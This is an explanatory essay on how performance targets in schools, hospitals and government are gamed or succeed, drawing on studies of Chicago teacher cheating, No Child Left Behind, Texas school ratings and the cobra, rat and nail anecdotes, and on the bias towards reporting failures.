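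An honest class can have strange answers or an extreme jump and fall in scores by luck, but ordinary classes rarely have both. Suppose a city has 1,000 classes, and 14 of the 50 with the strangest answers also have an extreme jump and fall in scores. If only 3 would be expected from the pattern among ordinary classes, Jacob and Levitt would attribute the other 11, or 1.1% of all classes, to cheating. In Chicago, they estimated that cheating occurred in 1.1% to 2.1% of classes on any one test, depending on the cutoff they used. They estimated that 3.4% to 5.6% of classes cheated on at least one of the year's four tests, which they summarise as 4–5%.

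The true figure is probably higher. Jacob and Levitt chose not to count teachers who filled in the blanks at the end of pupils' papers, which seems to have been common. Their method also missed many of the changes they made to their own data as a test. When they altered three answers for a quarter of a class, it detected the change only 4% of the time, and when they altered six answers for half the class, it still missed more than two-fifths of cases. But when they simulated an outstanding teacher whose pupils made equally large gains, it wrongly flagged the class only 2% of the time.

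In 2002 the city let them test the method by re-examining more than 100 classes a few weeks after the official exam, under conditions that ruled out cheating by teachers. The table gives the reading results in the test's standard score units, except that the row for randomly chosen classes combines reading and maths, because each of those classes took only one of the two tests.

| Type of class | Gain over the year, official exam | Gain over the year, retest |
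|---|---|---|
| Most likely to have cheated | 28.8 | 12.6 |
| Suspected of cheating to hide bad teaching | 16.6 | 7.8 |
| Large gains but normal answers | 20.6 | 21.1 |
| Chosen at random | 14.5 | 12.2 |

The average gain for all Chicago classes was 14.3. Pupils in the classes most likely to have cheated had actually learned nearly that much, so the cheating ruined the measure without obviously reducing their learning much. Pupils in the second group had learned only about half as much as usual, and the false scores hid this from anyone who might have helped them.

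Cheating also rose with the stakes. In classes one standard deviation below average, the probation and repeat-a-year policies each raised the cheating rate on a given test by roughly 0.4 to 0.7 percentage points, compared with an average rate of 1.1%. Classes with average or better pupils showed no increase. This is unusually direct support for Campbell's law, because the test stayed the same while its consequences changed, and cheating increased where the new penalties were a real threat.

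An early version of Jacob and Levitt's study, as described by the Chicago Reporter, attributed no more than 10% of Chicago's score gains from 1993 to 1999 to cheating. Coaching, other kinds of gaming and real learning must account for the rest. Jacob and Levitt cite studies which found that schools tried to feed pupils more calories on test days and were especially likely to suspend disruptive pupils during official testing.

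### Did pupils learn more?

The No Child Left Behind Act of 2002 extended this kind of pressure to the whole country by requiring every state to test pupils each year, rate schools on the results and intervene in schools that didn't improve enough. Dee and Jacob estimated the law's effect in *The Impact of No Child Left Behind on Student Achievement* (2011) by comparing states that already had a similar system, where the law changed less, with states that didn't. They measured learning with NAEP, a separate national test, so coaching for a state test would raise their estimate only if it also raised NAEP scores.

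By 2007 No Child Left Behind had raised average fourth-grade maths scores by 0.23 standard deviations, enough to move an average pupil from the 50th percentile to the 59th. Eighth-grade maths also improved, particularly among groups that had tended to score low, but there was no sign of a gain in fourth-grade reading. A companion study, *The Impact of No Child Left Behind on Students, Teachers, and Schools* (2010), found that the maths gains went mainly to younger pupils, especially disadvantaged ones.

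State tests overstated progress under the same law. Researchers found the gap of 0.08 standard deviations in 26 states over 2003–05, just after the law took effect. If the gap had kept growing at that rate until 2007, state scores would have overstated four years of progress by about 0.16 standard deviations. By then, fourth-graders' maths was 0.23 standard deviations better than it would have been without the law. The two figures cover different mixes of states and subjects, so they aren't directly comparable, but they show how a testing programme can inflate scores and still improve learning. In reading, the law seems to have inflated scores without improving learning.

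Wales, by contrast, took pressure off its schools. From 1992 the government published every secondary school's exam results in both England and Wales, and newspapers ranked schools by the share of pupils with at least five good passes at GCSE, the exams pupils take at 16. In July 2001 the new Welsh government stopped publishing the tables, while the exams and most of the school system stayed the same. *A natural experiment in school accountability* (Burgess, Wilson and Worth, 2010) compared Wales with England, much as Propper and colleagues had compared English hospitals with Scottish ones.

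After Wales abolished school league tables, the share of Welsh pupils with five good passes fell by 3.4 percentage points relative to England. The average pupil's results dropped by 1.92 grades in total, equivalent to about one grade lower in each of two subjects. Schools in the top quarter of the tables showed no effect. Abolishing the tables also had no consistent effect on the separation of rich and poor pupils, which critics often blame on league tables. The University of Bristol's *Raising school attainment and informing parent choice* credits the study with helping to reverse the Welsh policy in 2011.

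The fall in Wales was about as large on a measure that the tables had not published, so English schools weren't just pushing a few more pupils over the five-pass line. But both measures come from the same exams, so a school that coaches hard for GCSEs will raise both. The study is therefore stronger evidence of lower grades among Welsh pupils than of less knowledge. Even so, colleges and employers use GCSE grades, so pupils still benefit from better grades gained through coaching.

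Chetty, Friedman and Rockoff (2014), in *Measuring the Impacts of Teachers II*, examined whether teachers who raise test scores also improve pupils' later lives. They linked school records to tax records for more than one million American children. They then estimated each teacher's value-added, meaning how much the teacher raises pupils' scores beyond what the pupils' earlier results and circumstances would predict. Pupils of teachers with high value-added were more likely to attend college, earned more, and were less likely to have children as teenagers. An earlier version, *The Long-Term Impacts of Teachers* (2011), reports that a single year with a teacher one standard deviation higher in value-added raised earnings at age 28 by about 1%.

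This is strong evidence that test scores can identify good teaching, but schools did not generally use value-added to pay or dismiss these teachers, so it shows only that the measure was sound before it became a target. A bonus for value-added would reward both a teacher who raises scores by explaining fractions well, which may change pupils' prospects, and one who raises them by drilling old exam papers, which may not.

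### Threats and prizes in Texas

Texas offers a better test, because its schools were under pressure and researchers could follow their pupils into adult life. From the mid-1990s the state rated each high school by the share of tenth-graders who passed exams in maths, reading and writing. Each school received the rating earned by its weakest group of pupils in their weakest subject, nearly always maths. To avoid being rated "Low-Performing", which could lead to a principal losing their job, a school needed 25% of each group to pass in 1995 and 50% by 2000. A "Recognized" rating brought prestige and sometimes a small bonus, and required 70% at first and 80% from 1998.

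In Texas, the share of pupils passing the eighth-grade maths exam rose from about 58% to 91% in six years, which admirers called the "Texas miracle". But an analysis of the questions found that the test had become easier between 1995 and 1998. *School Accountability, Postsecondary Attainment, and Earnings* (Deming, Cohodes and colleagues, 2016) therefore focused on college and earnings, which schools can't easily manipulate.

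Because the required pass rate rose over time, the researchers could compare pupils from different years at the same school. A school where 40% of pupils were likely to pass was safe in 1995 but at serious risk of falling short by 1998, even if its pupils were no different. The comparison covered nearly 890,000 pupils who started high school between 1995 and 1999. The table shows the effects on pupils who had earlier failed an eighth-grade exam. Without the pressure on schools, about 10% of these pupils would attend a four-year college, and average earnings for the whole group would be about $14,000 a year at age 25.

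| Effect on pupils who had failed an eighth-grade exam | School at risk of "Low-Performing" | School close to "Recognized" |
|---|---|---|
| Passed tenth-grade maths on time | +4.7 points | No clear change |
| Newly placed in special education | −0.3 points | +2.4 points |
| Attended a four-year college | +1.9 points | −1.8 points |
| Earned a bachelor's degree | +1.3 points | −0.7 points |
| Annual earnings at 25 | +$298 | −$748 |

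The same state exam, in the same years, helped weak pupils in some schools and harmed them in others. Deming and colleagues attribute this to which response was easiest for each school. Pupils in special education could take the exam, but their scores didn't count towards the rating. Suppose a school has 100 pupils, 78 of whom will pass, and needs 80% to be rated Recognized. If it moves three failing pupils into special education, its rate becomes 78 out of 97, or 80.4%. A school with 200 pupils, 80 of whom will pass, would have to move 23 failing pupils to get from 40% to 45%. Moving that many unnoticed would be hard, so the school has to teach more maths.

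The schools in the study looked much like these two. Those at risk of a Low-Performing rating averaged 212 pupils per year group, and 56% had passed eighth-grade maths. Those close to Recognized averaged 114 pupils, with a pass rate of 84%. At the schools close to Recognized, low scorers became more than twice as likely to enter special education and passed fewer maths courses. They were, if anything, slightly more likely to graduate, but the extra graduates had special-education diplomas that didn't require the exit exam. When Deming and colleagues adjusted for special-education status, the harm to these pupils disappeared. This suggests that the reclassification caused the harm, though this adjustment can't prove it.

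In the schools under threat, the effect on earnings is about as large as the effect of a better teacher in Chetty and colleagues' work. These results don't show whether Texas as a whole gained from rating its schools, because every school in the comparison was part of the system. They do suggest that a target aimed at preventing very poor results did good, while a target that schools could reach by excluding a few children seriously harmed some of those children.

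### Is the test to blame?

Supporters of testing often argue that teaching to the test is a problem only when the test is bad, because preparing children for an exam that covers what they should know is simply teaching. The Texas exam was easy to teach to because the state released the questions after each sitting, the content hardly changed from 1994 to 1999, and the maths in the tenth-grade exam was at about eighth-grade level.

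Suppose a maths course has 200 topics and the exam covers 40 of them. If examiners pick a fresh 40 at random each year, a teacher who wants high scores does best by teaching all 200. If they always pick from the same 60, the teacher can drill only those, and pupils can get full marks after learning less than a third of the course. On this view, score inflation comes mostly from predictable exams, and examiners can reduce it by varying the questions more.

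The usual answer is that no feasible test covers all of education. NAEP covers a lot of material by giving different pupils different questions, so it can't give each child a fair mark. A city that uses marks to decide which children repeat a year has to ask them all much the same questions in a limited time. In Chicago, each section of the exam had 30 to 60 questions and lasted 30 to 75 minutes. Even the best maths exam won't test history, curiosity or persistence. Teaching these is the kind of unmeasured work at risk of neglect in Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, and Jacob and Levitt cite evidence that schools did shift effort away from untested areas.

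Both arguments have merit, but they apply to different losses. Less predictable questions would reduce score inflation in maths, but they wouldn't give schools a reason to teach music. Adult outcomes are some of the best evidence of how much pupils lose in subjects and qualities that the exam leaves out, because they depend on much more than one exam. In Texas, pupils at schools under threat also passed more advanced maths courses, such as algebra II and precalculus, which went well beyond the exam, so their schools had evidently done more than drill them for it. But earnings at 25 can't show whether those pupils were more curious than they would otherwise have been, or whether they read for pleasure.

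## What do critics and defenders of performance measurement disagree about?

Critics and defenders of performance measurement disagree mainly about attaching rewards and penalties to measures, and about what would happen if governments stopped doing so. Both sides accept that measures can mislead and that some are worth having. Both can also find support in Texas, where some schools moved weak pupils into special education and others taught weak pupils more maths.

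### The case against

The historian Jerry Muller (2018) makes the critics' best-known case in *The Tyranny of Metrics*. He attacks "metric fixation", the belief that organisations should replace experienced judgement with standardised numbers and motivate people by rewarding or punishing them according to those numbers. He does not object to police using crime reports to decide where to send patrol cars. But if officers' promotion depends on the crime rate in their district, some will downgrade crimes or not record them. Surgeons can likewise learn by comparing their results, but when the results are public, some refuse the patients most likely to die.

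Muller also argues that measurement does harm even when nobody cheats. Staff spend time compiling figures that nobody reads, and managers avoid projects that may take years to produce results. His example in an essay for Aeon is the team of intelligence analysts who found Osama bin Laden after years in which any measure of their output would have been zero. But a team that was never going to find him would have had the same record in those years, and a manager still needs some way to tell the two apart.

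In a 1995 paper, the economist Peter Smith listed eight side effects of publishing performance data in the public sector.

| Smith's term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Tunnel vision | Staff neglect unmeasured work | A school cuts music to make time for reading |
| Suboptimisation | A unit does well at the expense of the whole | A police district drives drug dealers into the next one |
| Myopia | Staff favour quick results | A company cuts research to raise this quarter's profit |
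| Measure fixation | Staff satisfy the number but not its purpose | A doctor's surgery meets a 48-hour target by refusing to book further ahead |
| Misrepresentation | Staff falsify the data | An ambulance service "corrects" its response times |
| Misinterpretation | Readers draw the wrong conclusion | A newspaper blames a hospital for deaths that reflect sicker patients |
| Gaming | Staff manipulate their performance for later advantage | A manager holds back this year to get an easier target next year |
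| Ossification | Staff stop experimenting | A clinic avoids a new method that might lower its score at first |

Smith used "gaming" more narrowly than most writers do. Only one of the eight effects he listed involves false data, so accurate figures would not satisfy the critics. He also offered remedies. His list doesn't show how often each effect occurs.

The accounting scholar Michael Power examined auditors and inspectors in *The Audit Society* (1997). An inspector who can't judge a university's teaching usually checks whether the university has procedures for monitoring it, which gives the university a reason to produce good paperwork. Power thought the paperwork might have little connection with the teaching, or that staff might change the teaching to make it easier to audit. He accepted that some checking is necessary, but his argument counts against the view that audits will make targets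 safe to use.

Beryl Radin, a scholar of public administration, drew mostly on American federal programmes in *Challenging the Performance Movement* (2006). She accepted that the public is entitled to hold agencies to account, but doubted that one system of measurement could suit them all. Politicians often support the same programme for different reasons. One may want a job-training scheme to place people quickly, while another wants it to reach people whom employers ignore. Even a carefully designed single score has to favour one of these aims.

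### The case for

Kelman (2016), in *The performance measures that managers hate*, argues that measures can improve an agency's work by motivating staff, steering effort away from low priorities, and showing managers whether a change has helped. Kelman ran federal procurement policy under President Clinton and taught public management at Harvard. Many of his cases are modest. In one, from Nextgov's *Measuring for management* (2023), an organisation tracked electronic payments every week and showed each unit how it compared with the others. The organisation's use of paper cheques fell from 12% to 8%, although cheques were going out of use anyway.

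Michael Barber relied on larger cases. From 2001 to 2005 he ran Tony Blair's Delivery Unit, which pursued a short list of targets for hospitals, schools, crime and transport and reported regularly to the prime minister. Kelman credits him with the phrase "hitting the target but missing the point", so he knew the main objection to targets. He thought pressure from central government could bring a service from awful to adequate but could not make it excellent.

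In *Why Measure Performance?*, Robert Behn (2003), another Harvard scholar, joked about people who use measures "to beat up on some underperforming agency". He listed eight better-defined uses: to evaluate, control, budget, motivate, promote, celebrate, learn and improve. He argued that no single measure suits all eight. For instance, a yearly figure may be enough for a budget, but a manager who wants to fix a problem needs to know this week where it is.

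In *The PerformanceStat Potential* (2014; reviewed by Kamarck for the Brookings Institution in *Performance, evidence and the missing link*), Behn studied leaders who meet often with their managers to review recent data and follow up on earlier decisions. The New York police began such meetings, called CompStat, in 1994, and Baltimore's city government adapted them as CitiStat. Behn concedes that an agency can copy the meetings and charts without getting the results, because much depends on the leader. Crime also fell in many American cities that didn't use CompStat, so its effect is hard to isolate.

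Critics also use Baltimore as an example. In an interview with Rorotoko, Muller illustrates his argument with *The Wire*, a television drama in which the city's police downgrade crimes to meet a target. The series is fiction, but its creators had worked in Baltimore as a crime reporter and a detective.

### Compared with what?

Kelman's main reply to the critics is that they compare imperfect measures with perfect ones. In *Bad performance metrics revisited* (2016), he argues that they should compare them with no measures at all. The question then becomes what people do when nobody measures them.

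Muller hopes professionals will use their judgement, but that can fail badly too. A 2001 public inquiry examined children's heart surgery at the Bristol Royal Infirmary, where surgeons had worked largely free of outside scrutiny. It estimated that 30 to 35 more babies died after open-heart operations there between 1991 and 1995 than would have died at a typical English unit. Bristol had plenty of data that should have raised questions, but nobody took responsibility for acting on it. Muller could reply that he favours measurement for diagnosis, but the surgeons had every chance to diagnose the problem themselves. The case suggests that outsiders sometimes have to use the figures to judge practitioners.

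Removing metrics doesn't stop gaming either. A reader who commented on Muller's essay pointed out that ambitious employees also work to satisfy a manager's vague, unwritten criteria. In government, procedural rules may take the place of targets. In Mathematica's *Jennifer Pahlka on Government in the Digital Age*, Pahlka, founder of the civic technology group Code for America, describes an "accountability trap" in which public servants are supposed to get results but their careers depend on following procedure, even when it gets in the way.

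The best evidence on the comparison comes from Scottish hospitals, which faced weaker penalties than English hospitals and had longer waits, and from Welsh schools, where grades fell after the league tables ended. Scotland still counted its patients and Wales kept its exams, so these cases show what happened when there was less pressure but measurement continued. Muller objects to the pressure, so they count against him more directly than a comparison with places that collected no data would.

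The defenders' case is strongest for the worst performers. Muller agrees that metrics can help identify especially bad cases, according to The American Scholar's *Foes of Judgment*. The two sides disagree about whether identifying them is enough. The University of Bristol's *Targets and Terror* reports that market-style reforms in the 1990s did not greatly reduce English hospital waits. Waits fell under the later targets, though spending also rose. In Texas, the threat of a bad rating helped weak pupils, but the chance of a good one harmed them. Both results fit Barber's view that targets are better at preventing failure than at producing excellence.

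### Do targets crowd out motivation?

Muller argues that narrow targets set by outsiders make work duller and drive away the people with the most initiative. The Blavatnik School of Government's *Performance, not theatre* argues that measurement can strengthen motivation if it shows people how their work helps the public. Kelman adds that many studies have found that people do better with a specific, ambitious goal.

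These claims can all be true, because a goal differs from a payment for reaching it. Deci, Koestner and Ryan pooled 128 experiments in 1999. People who expected a tangible reward for an interesting task were less likely to continue it when free to choose, while people who received praise were more likely to. Much of this research had students or children doing puzzles and similar tasks, and a nurse with a career and colleagues is in a very different position. The findings support caution about bonuses for work people already care about, but they don't show that measuring a task makes people lose interest in it.

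Muller, a critic of performance measurement, and Kelman, an enthusiast, give almost the same advice about who should help design the measures. Muller wants teachers, nurses and police officers to help develop them, and Kelman wants working managers to help set theirs. Muller also writes in his book that the more people agree with the goals behind a reward, the more likely they are to respond in ways that make the measure more valid.

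### Are the harms built in?

On the pessimistic side, the economist Burton Weisbrod argues in *Why Strong Rewards in Government and Nonprofit Programs Don't Work* (2025) that gaming undermines well-meant financial incentives in many public programmes. He calls this a social version of Heisenberg's principle, under which measuring a thing disturbs it.

*Building less-flawed metrics* (Manheim 2023) takes a middle position. Manheim credits metrics with improvements in business, medicine and education, and thinks their flaws can be reduced but not removed. He traces failures to four causes: data that are easy to collect but irrelevant, imperfect correlation with the goal, rewards for things that don't cause the goal, and goals that are unclear or in conflict. A teacher who gives marks for asking questions because good pupils ask them makes the third mistake. Better design can help with the first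 three. For the fourth, which is Radin's problem, he proposes that people agree on a compromise before they choose a metric. If they can't agree, he thinks an incoherent metric is often worse than none.

When Kelman asked a class of government managers what they would do with a troublesome measure in their own organisation, 70% said they would change it, 19% would keep it as it was, and some 11% would scrap it. The managers had just taken three classes from an enthusiast, and the poll didn't measure whether their changes worked. But some of the changes were clearly sensible. One agency had judged its staff on how fast they closed contracts, including contracts that had to wait for another agency's audit. It began to count only the contracts its staff were able to close.

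Performance measures can do harm even when no one acts in bad faith, because people tend to forget that a measure only stands in for something else. Researchers call this surrogation. Government Executive's *When Performance Goals Backfire* (2019) describes it as pervasive and gives the example of Wells Fargo, the American bank whose employees opened millions of accounts to meet sales targets. But those employees were also under heavy pressure, so the case is a poor test of surrogation alone.

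### Three responses to pressure

Cedric Chin, who writes about business, complains that Goodhart's law describes a problem without helping anybody solve it. He prefers an idea from followers of the quality-control statistician W. Edwards Deming. According to Changelog's *Goodhart's Law isn't as useful as you might think*, the idea is that people under pressure to reach a number can improve the system, distort the system or distort the data. For example, an emergency department near its four-hour limit can speed up its tests, send a patient to a ward unnecessarily or record a false time. Lean Blog's *NHS 4-Hour ER Targets* (2008) traces the idea to Brian Joiner, a statistician who followed Deming, and adds that distortion is usually easier than improvement.

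Deming's followers blame many failed targets on managers who ignore what a system can do. Suppose a hospital treats an average of 90% of patients on time each week, and chance variation in the weekly figure is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 2 points. The hospital will reach 95% in about one week in 160. A manager who praises staff after a 93% week and shouts at them after an 87% week is reacting to chance. If a minister insists on 95% every week, extra effort within the same system won't be enough, so the staff must change the system or fake the result.

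It is therefore useful to ask of any target what would make improvement the easiest response. To improve, staff need a method, enough money and time, and control over whatever has to change. Texas schools seem to have taught more maths where they couldn't reclassify enough pupils without being noticed. Lean Blog objects that the four-hour target was arbitrary and came with no method. Yet Gruber and colleagues found that it shortened stays and probably saved lives, which suggests that an arbitrary target can work when staff can find a method themselves.

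Amazon handled the problem by changing the measure. *Working Backwards* (2021), by the former Amazon executives Colin Bryar and Bill Carr, describes how the company tried to widen its range of products. Amazon first counted new product pages, and teams added pages for things that few people wanted. It then counted customer views of those pages, then the share of views in which the product was in stock, and finally the share in which it was also ready for two-day delivery. Each change made it harder to raise the number without helping customers. The account comes from insiders at a successful company, and there is no way to know how Amazon would have done with the original count.

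### Which safeguards work?

The simplest safeguard is to have someone else collect the data. RDCO's *Goodhart's Law Isn't as Useful as You Might Think* (2026) summarises Chin's account of Amazon, where the finance team, not the team under review, owns the figures. This makes the data harder to distort, which is consistent with the record. Price indices compiled outside the central bank have stayed credible, while a third of English ambulance services altered their own response times. But independent counting does little to stop people distorting the system. An outsider counting accounts at Wells Fargo would have found millions, but would have had to ask customers to learn that many had never requested one.

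Audits deter falsification by making it risky. Suppose a false record saves a hospital a £300 fine, and an auditor checks 5% of records at random. If the auditor always spots a false record and makes the hospital pay the original fine, the hospital loses money on average by falsifying once the extra penalty exceeds £5,700. Even without penalties, a random check shows how far to trust the figures. Chicago's retest of suspect classes was a good check because it repeated the measurement, whereas an auditor who only reads the school's procedures is open to Power's objection.

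Using several measures at once can reduce error. If their errors are independent and equally large, the average of four measures has half the error of one. LSE's *How a new measure can tell us about how government agencies are* (2025) describes a statistical model that combines many imperfect measures to estimate the performance of 27 American agencies and gives less weight to unhelpful ones. A second measure can also protect work that the first one leaves out. Kelman noticed that three of his students' five examples concerned speed, yet nobody with a speed target had proposed to measure quality as well. He suggests checking quality on a sample of cases if checking every one costs too much. Muller objects, in *The Tyranny of Metrics feat. Jerry Muller*, that every added metric takes time away from the work.

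American food aid shows what can happen when only one of two measures carries penalties. States face penalties for payment errors. The error rate adds overpayments and underpayments together, so a state that overpays by $4 and underpays by $2 in every $100 has a rate of 6%. FRAC (2026), an anti-hunger group, points out that wrongly refusing a family doesn't change the rate. Officials track wrongful refusals and procedural mistakes separately, but Congress ended the performance bonuses in 2018 and has since increased the cost to states of payment errors. Arizona's caseload fell by half between January 2025 and February 2026, and FRAC blames the pressure to avoid errors. Congress also tightened work requirements in 2025, so that pressure can't explain the whole fall.

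Manheim suggests leaving people uncertain about which measures will count, by keeping the choice secret, making it at random or making it afterwards. Suppose an employee could be scored on ten measures, and the bonus depends on the average of two drawn at random. The expected bonus is the same as if all ten counted, so the employer gets a similar incentive while measuring only a fifth as much. Employees who dislike risk have an extra reason not to neglect any of the ten. But someone who loses a bonus because of the draw may reasonably call that unfair, and Manheim accepts that secrecy can damage trust.

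Institutions can also retire measures before people learn to exploit them. Courty and Marschke studied a federal job-training programme in which managers learned to game each set of measures, the agency noticed and rewrote them, and the managers sometimes found new ways to game the revised ones. They conclude that such a system needs careful monitoring and perhaps frequent revision. Frequent revision makes it harder to compare new figures with old ones, which *The Half-Life of Metrics* gives as a common reason why institutions keep measures that have stopped working. An earlier version of Manheim's paper, *Building Less Flawed Metrics* (2020), proposes "pre-gaming", in which designers imagine how they would cheat before anyone else has the chance.

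The remaining safeguard is to lower the stakes. Theory supports this, as do some experienced defenders of measurement. Metzenbaum and Shea, in *Performance Accountability, Evidence, and Improvement*, warn that pay for performance often leads people to manipulate measures or choose timid targets. Both oversaw performance management at the White House budget office, Shea under George W. Bush and Metzenbaum under Barack Obama. Kelman had mixed feelings about the Bush administration's rating programme because it seemed designed to punish. But low stakes also give people less reason to improve, and Scotland's waiting-time figures were misleading even though penalties were mild.

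Dan Davies's *trying to do something you probably shouldn't* discusses a 2026 debate about government metrics between Pahlka and Dave Guarino, who has worked on making food aid easier to apply for. Pahlka thought the history of governments trying to get their metrics right was disappointing, despite finding it tempting to say that they just need to do so. In Complex Systems' *Decisions Nobody Made, policy edition, with Dave Guarino*, Guarino had earlier discussed the more basic problem that agencies often don't track how many people finish an application.

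Davies would prefer managers to agree on what a unit should produce and what it may spend, then leave it alone. He admits that hardly anyone has staff trustworthy enough for that. For everyone else, he endorses the recommendations in a summary Pahlka got from the AI model Claude, which were to use overlapping measures, replace them regularly, and investigate a bad figure before acting on it. An investigator can discover that a hospital's deaths rose because it took sicker patients, while an automatic fine can't take that into account. But staff who expect the investigation to end in dismissals will still have a reason to hide bad figures.

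## Are failed metrics reported more often than successful ones?

Critics and defenders of performance measurement both argue from cases, so the debate depends heavily on which cases people hear about. Three of the best known are a bounty on cobras in Delhi, a bounty on rats in Hanoi, and a Soviet factory that made useless nails. The cobra story is probably false, but good evidence shows that people gamed the rat bounty. Much of the nail factory's fame comes from a cartoon about a real problem.

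### Cobras in Delhi

In the usual version, British officials in colonial Delhi offered money for dead cobras, and local people began breeding cobras for the bounty. When the officials found out, they cancelled it. The breeders released their now worthless snakes, and Delhi ended up with more cobras than before.

The German economist Horst Siebert coined the term "cobra effect" in a 2001 book of that name. *The Cobra Effect and the Colonial Gaze* (Le Breton, 2024) describes how economists, business writers and academics then spread the story, despite little evidence for it. *Cobra skin and rat tails* (The Week, 2019) also calls it apocryphal. Officials pay for cobra skins in The Week's version but for tails in *Bounties, Grants, and Market-Making Entrepreneurship* (Lucas and Fuller, 2018), which calls the story an anecdote. The tails may have come from the Hanoi rat story.

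*How a 19th-Century Colonial Rumour Became an Economics Lesson*, by the Indian snake-rescue group Friends of Snakes Society, uses Victorian newspapers and government records to show that the bounties were real. In 1872 the government of Madras began paying two annas for each venomous snake, and the monthly count rose from 74 that March to 425,057 a year later. In May 1873, after paying out £15,728 in a year, the government halved the rate and limited it to cobras. A London newspaper mentioned an allegation that people had been breeding cobras for the money, but added that there seemed to be no limit to the number they could catch in the wild.

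The rumour grew in 1876, when a Yorkshire newspaper repeated an insinuation that nine-tenths of Bengal's dead cobras had been raised in back yards, which would have meant about 74,000 farmed cobras in a year. In 1877 officials in Bombay argued that a higher bounty would encourage breeding, but they cited no cases. Ten years later the government consulted the Bombay Natural History Society, whose secretary thought breeding "highly improbable" and had never heard of a cobra breeding in captivity. He suspected the rumour began with people who found snake eggs and kept them until they hatched, to see whether the young would earn a reward.

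Friends of Snakes Society found no record of a breeding operation or a prosecution, and concluded that the story that people bred snakes for the bounty is almost certainly untrue. The society also relies on Sir Joseph Fayrer, a senior medical official who wrote in 1891 that breeding would never pay because snakes grow too slowly. But Fayrer wanted more bounties, so he had a reason to dismiss an objection to them. A little breeding could also have escaped the records. There is even less support for the story's ending, in which the breeders release their snakes, since none of the documents the society quotes mentions it. Without that ending, the story is about fraud and no longer shows a target making the original problem worse.

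### Rats in Hanoi

The historian Michael Vann discovered the Hanoi case by accident in 1995, when he was a doctoral student working in the French colonial archives and sometimes asked for files with strange titles to amuse himself. He told Franceschini in *The Great Hanoi Rat Hunt* that one file, called "Destruction of Animals in the City", contained about a hundred forms with daily totals of rats killed between April and July 1902. The totals began in the hundreds and soon reached many thousands. Saigoneer's *The Great Hanoi Rat Massacre* gives the peak as 20,112 on 21 June.

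The file contained little explanation of the figures. Vann told Gilbert (2018), in *Interview with Michael G. Vann*, that he pieced the story together over about six years from other archives, memoirs and medical records. French officials feared that the rats in the city's new sewers would bring plague. They offered about a cent per rat and asked only for the tail, because they didn't want thousands of corpses at city hall. After about three months, the officials discovered live rats without tails, rat farms in villages outside the city, and smugglers bringing in rats from all over northern Vietnam.

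People did game the Hanoi bounty, but the daily totals don't show how many tails came from farmed rats. Nor do they show whether the rat population rose or fell, because nobody counted the living rats. John, Caldwell and colleagues (2024) write in *Dead rats, dopamine, performance metrics, and peacock tails* that when the bounty ended, people freed their rats and the population surged. In his interviews with Franceschini and Gilbert, Vann describes the farming and smuggling but no surge.

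Vann opened the file on the Hanoi rat bounty because its title amused him. He published an article about it in 2003 and assumed that a few dozen colleagues had read it. In 2012 the producers of *Freakonomics*, a popular economics programme, asked him for an interview because the case illustrated "perverse incentives", a term he had never heard. They would have had no reason to call if the bounty had reduced the number of rats. Economists and business journalists then began to cite him.

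### Nails in the Soviet Union

Campbell used Soviet nail factories as an example of a distorted target, and many writers have done so since. The best-known source is a cartoon in the Soviet satirical magazine *Krokodil*, apparently from 1954. It shows one giant nail hanging from a crane. A worker asks who needs it, and an official replies that it doesn't matter because the factory has fulfilled its plan.

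*Newsweek* published a more specific version in 1957. A factory in Kuibyshev supposedly made only small nails when its quota was set by number, and only large ones after planners changed the quota to weight. This may be a factual report, or a joke to which someone had added a location.

The problem behind the joke was real. In 1959 Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, complained that factories made chandeliers heavy because their plans were set in tons. The economist Alec Nove gave the similar example of sheet steel that was too thick. These cases make the nail story believable, but they don't show what share of Soviet output had this problem.

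The satirical magazine *Krokodil* is not a balanced sample of Soviet management. Klinova and Trofimov (2017), in a Russian study of how it portrayed economic managers negatively, found that it put most emphasis on practices that harmed the state, such as mismanagement and red tape. Its cartoonists had little reason to draw a manager who made ordinary nails in useful sizes. Scholars can be drawn to failures too. Nutter, Borenstein and Kaufman (1962) warned in *The Data*, part of a book on Soviet industrial growth, that defects in official statistics are "more easily seen than virtues", so the statistics may seem worse than they are.

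### What a collection of failures can show

Researchers call this problem selecting on the outcome, which means choosing cases because they had the result being studied. A doctor who examines only patients who died after an operation may learn how it kills people, but not how often, because that requires knowing how many people had the operation. Stories about failed targets rarely include the equivalent denominator, which is the total number of targets set.

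Even a very low failure rate can produce many stories of failure. Suppose organisations set a million targets, 1% of them fail badly, and somebody writes about one in every hundred of those failures. That gives 100 true and alarming stories, enough to fill a book, although 99% of the targets did not fail badly.

Reports that include some successes can still mislead. Suppose 100 out of 1,000 targets fail. If writers report 9% of the failures and 1% of the successes, readers will hear about nine failures and nine successes. Half the cases they know about are failures, but the true share is a tenth. In general, if a share p of targets fail and people are k times as likely to report a failure as a success, then

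reported failure share = kp / (kp + 1 − p)

The same reported share can come from very different realities:

| True failure share (p) | How much likelier people are to report a failure (k) | Reported failure share |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 49 times | 50% |
| 10% | 9 times | 50% |
| 50% | Equally likely | 50% |
| 90% | One-ninth as likely | 50% |

If a collector accepts only failures, the reported share of failures is 100% whether the true share is 1% or 99%. The formula also assumes that every reported failure happened. If some were invented, as the cobra story probably was, the reported share is even further from the true share.

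There is no good estimate of k for targets. To measure it, a researcher would need a complete list of some type of target, drawn up before anyone knew the results, and would then check which ones people wrote about. The histories of the stock examples suggest that k is above 1 in popular writing, but they don't show whether it is 2 or 50. If a tenth of targets fail, failures make up 18% of reported cases when k is 2 and 85% when k is 50.

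### Two lists without a denominator

In a 2024 article in *Behavioral and Brain Sciences*, John and colleagues proposed that a single mechanism, which they call proxy failure, lies behind Goodhart's law and similar ideas in many fields. The article includes a table of about two dozen examples, from school tests to peacocks' tails, and cites Siebert's book for one of them, the cobra effect. The table has a column for claims of failure but none for proxies that worked.

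The journal published 20 commentaries by 35 people. In their reply, John and colleagues wrote that if they had described a general pattern, there would almost certainly be many more examples, and that the examples they received had strengthened their intuition. They acknowledged that some didn't fit their original definition, because the proxy had been poor from the start rather than becoming worse under pressure.

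Further examples are reasonable evidence that proxy failure occurs in many fields, which was a large part of what John and colleagues wanted to show. But we can learn very little from them about how common it is. Suppose each commentator knows of 100 proxies. If 2% of all proxies fail, each commentator still has about an 87% chance of knowing at least one failure. If half fail, the chance is practically 100%. An invitation to discuss proxy failure would therefore bring in plenty of examples either way.

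*Proxyeconomics, a theory and model of proxy-based competition and cultural evolution* (Braganza, 2022), an earlier paper by one of the four, has a similar table. It pairs science, medicine, education, politics and markets with "corruption claims" such as overtreatment and teaching to the test. Each claim may be right, but the table doesn't show how much medical treatment is unnecessary or how much teaching is drilling for tests.

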